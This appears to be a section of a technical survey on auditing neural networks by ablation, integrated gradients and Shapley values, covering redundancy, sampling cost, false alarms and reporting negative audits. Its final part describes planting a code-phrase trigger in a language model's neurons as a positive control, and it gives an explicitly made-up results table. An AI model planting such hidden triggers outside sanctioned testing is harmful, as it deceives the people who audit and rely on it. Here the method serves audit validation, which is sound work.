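Integrated gradients is less reliable in real networks. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that parts of the path where the output hardly changes can still strongly influence the attribution scores for image classifiers. Discarding those parts made the scores more faithful to the model.

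The method also failed to find the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.581 for a version of integrated gradients, slightly worse than single ablation and not far above chance. Gradients computed after removing the name movers reached 0.767. Comparing the model before and after the removal, as conditional co-ablation does, worked even better. Removing part of the circuit first was therefore the better remedy in this case, but an auditor has to know which part to remove.

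### Learning a ranking by training

Arora and colleagues replace the fixed formula with a training procedure. Each unit has a score *s*ᵢ, which starts at zero. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It draws a random budget *k*, the number of units to keep.
2. It gives each unit a setting between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (fully kept), equal to σ(*s*ᵢ + *c*), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The program chooses *c* so that the settings sum to *k*.
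3. It runs the model with each activation mixed in that proportion with its value on another input.
4. It adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour better.

Because the budget varies, the scores have to work for both small and large groups, and each larger group contains the smaller ones. In the capped example, small budgets bring the total below 1, so the units receive a nonzero gradient. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients, which further training can improve on. Their neuron-level experiments on Llama 3.1 8B used 5,000 training steps per task.

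The method leads the *MIB* ranking with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score's known weaknesses are that it is unbounded and depends mostly on large circuits. On a measure that rewards small circuits, integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better than the method, unless training sampled small budgets more often.

Like pruning, this training searches for sufficient groups, so it can still rank a spare copy low. To disable a behaviour, an auditor would have to remove the group it finds, then repeat the search on the remaining units.

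### The Shapley value

A redundant unit's effect depends on which other units are present, so a fairer measure averages over many combinations. Game theorists have such a measure, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members. For a network, let *V*(*S*) be the score of the behaviour when only the units in *S* are on. The Shapley value of unit *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* and *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

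The sum covers every group *S* that leaves out unit *i*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such groups that are the same size as *S*. The result equals the average rise in the score when unit *i* is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching the units on one by one. Ghorbani and Zou repeat the proof that this is the only way of dividing the full score that gives zero to units that never affect it, gives equal shares to interchangeable units, and, when the score is a sum of several scores, gives each unit the sum of its shares of those scores.

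Two interchangeable units with the output max(*A*, *B*) can be added in either order. If *A* comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and *B* adds nothing. If *B* comes first, the credit is reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each unit a Shapley value of 0.5, although removing either one alone has no effect. In the capped example, each of the 16 units gets 1/16 (0.0625), the same as under integrated gradients. This agreement has a mathematical basis, since *AttributionLab* (2023) describes integrated gradients as the Shapley value's counterpart for continuous changes.

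A Shapley value alone does not reveal redundancy, as the table shows for three rules that each output 1 when both units are on.

| Rule | Effect of removing one unit | Shapley value of each unit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(*A*, *B*) | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average: (*A* + *B*)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND: min(*A*, *B*) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column follows the definition in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022), which takes the value of the pair treated as a single unit and subtracts each unit's value when the other is absent. A negative result indicates overlap, and a positive one that the units depend on each other. In these examples, comparing the Shapley value with the effect of removing one unit gives the same answer with less computation.

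### Shapley values in brains and networks

The idea came to neural networks from brain research. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) studied small evolved networks that control simulated agents. It gave each neuron a contribution value chosen to predict performance after several neurons were lost together, and these values predicted it much better than single lesions did. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced the version based on Shapley values. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (Keinan, Kaufman and colleagues, 2004) applied the approach to spatial attention in cats, using lesions and temporary deactivation of brain regions.

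Fakhar and Hilgetag compared the two kinds of test on a 19-neuron network that plays the arcade game *Space Invaders*. Removing neuron 0 hardly changed the game score, but neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value in the network. Removing the loop from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection.

This happens because neuron 0, when active, makes the agent do nothing. Its loop normally keeps it inactive, but without the loop another neuron overexcites it and the agent freezes. Removing the whole neuron removes both the loop and the harmful input, so the agent keeps playing. Removing neuron 0 alone therefore showed correctly that the intact network can do without it. The Shapley value measures a unit's average contribution across many damaged networks, so an auditor should not report it as the effect of losing the unit.

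Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, replacing each removed filter's output with its mean. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. For individual image classes, ranking filters by Shapley value identified the critical ones better than ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone.

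Ghorbani and Zou also used the method to audit a network that classified gender from photographs of faces. The network was correct for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a balanced set of faces raised this to 81.9%.

The game-theoretic method in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* is a newer form of this analysis. It maps each unit's contributions to the parts of an output, such as the pixels of an image, instead of giving the unit a single value.

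### The cost of sampling

Researchers cannot calculate exact Shapley values for a large network, so they average each unit's credit over random orders. The standard error (the typical chance error in the average) is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. For the two interchangeable units, each order gives a unit a credit of either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500 orders. Each order requires about as many runs as there are units.

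Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation in two ways. When removing filters in a given order, they stopped once the network had lost most of its accuracy and counted the contributions of the remaining filters as zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the second measure reduced the number of samples needed per filter from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

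At 1,000 runs per second, 1,000 orderings of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 5.3 days for a single prompt.

Sampling removal orders has the same problem as sampling random groups. Suppose a network breaks after losing 10% of its units, and any one of six units is enough for a behaviour. An order reveals the group only if all six are among the first 10% removed, which happens once in a million orders. In 3,000 orders, the chance of seeing this at least once is about 0.3%. A redundant pair would appear in about 30 of the 3,000 orders. Shapley sampling can therefore find pairs in a fragile network but will usually miss larger groups of perfect substitutes.

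### False alarms

Searching through many units produces false alarms as well as misses. If none of the 458,752 neurons had any effect and an auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, about 23,000 would appear to have one by chance. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this error in a language model with random weights. Without correcting for the number of tests, they found parts of its activations that seemed to track whether film reviews were positive.

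The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each neuron must then meet a level of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which requires an effect about 5.3 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96 for a single test. Testing all pairs raises this threshold to 7.2 standard errors, and testing all groups of six raises it to 12. The threshold thus rises slowly as more groups are tested, and the main obstacle is the number of runs.

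The correction makes small effects harder to find. A true effect of exactly 5.3 standard errors passes only half the time, because chance moves the measurement down as often as up. An effect has to be about 6.2 standard errors to have an 80% chance of detection, compared with 2.8 for a single uncorrected test. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, the auditor needs nearly five times as many prompts to detect an effect of the same size. More prompts do not help detect effects below the measurement floor if the rounding error is the same in every run.

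It takes less computation to choose candidates using half of the prompts and test only those candidates on the other half. With 100 candidates, the threshold falls to about 3.5 standard errors. The second half also gives less biased estimates of the effects, because chance usually inflates the largest effects found in a large search.

Correcting for the number of tests does not rule out effects that are real but uninformative. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend running the same analysis on networks with randomized weights. With 20 randomized networks, the probability that the trained network gives the most extreme result by chance is 1/21, just under 5%.

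### Reporting an audit that found nothing

"No unit mattered" can mean that the concept is absent, that several units share it, or that the test was too weak to detect it. Better statistics cannot settle the matter if units are redundant. Méloux and colleagues argue that this problem calls for different interventions, not more data. A reader can judge a negative audit only if its report states what the auditor tried:

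- The units, with their layers and the positions in the text where the auditor changed them. An audit of MLP neurons at the last token does not cover attention heads or earlier tokens.
- The sizes of the groups and how the auditor chose them. "All pairs among the 100 units with the highest integrated-gradient scores" is a much weaker search than "all pairs".
- The inputs, including whether the concept was present in them and whether the model showed the behaviour.
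- The replacement values, and whether they came from a content-matched control.
- The smallest effect that the audit would probably have detected, the score used to measure it, and the correction for the number of tests.
- The result of a positive control, which tests whether the same procedure can find a concept that is known to be there.

A positive control can use units that researchers have already identified. Shilov and colleagues, for example, checked their attribution scores against known arithmetic neurons. A positive control can also use a planted concept. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* does this for brain research by simulating patients in whom either one or two regions determine the deficit.

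To plant a concept in a language model, an engineer could edit several neurons so that each responds to a code phrase and is strong enough to trigger a particular word without the others. A second person, who doesn't know which neurons these are, then runs the whole audit on prompts that include the phrase. Varying the number of neurons shows how much redundancy the audit can handle. Made-up results might look like this:

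| Neurons carrying the planted concept | Audits that found it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 18 of 20 |
| 6 | 1 of 20 |

An auditor with these results could say that the search would probably have found a concept of similar strength in one or two neurons, but not one shared by six. Even with the perfect score in the first row, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A hand-built concept may also be easier to find than one the model learned in training, so the miss rate for real concepts could be higher.
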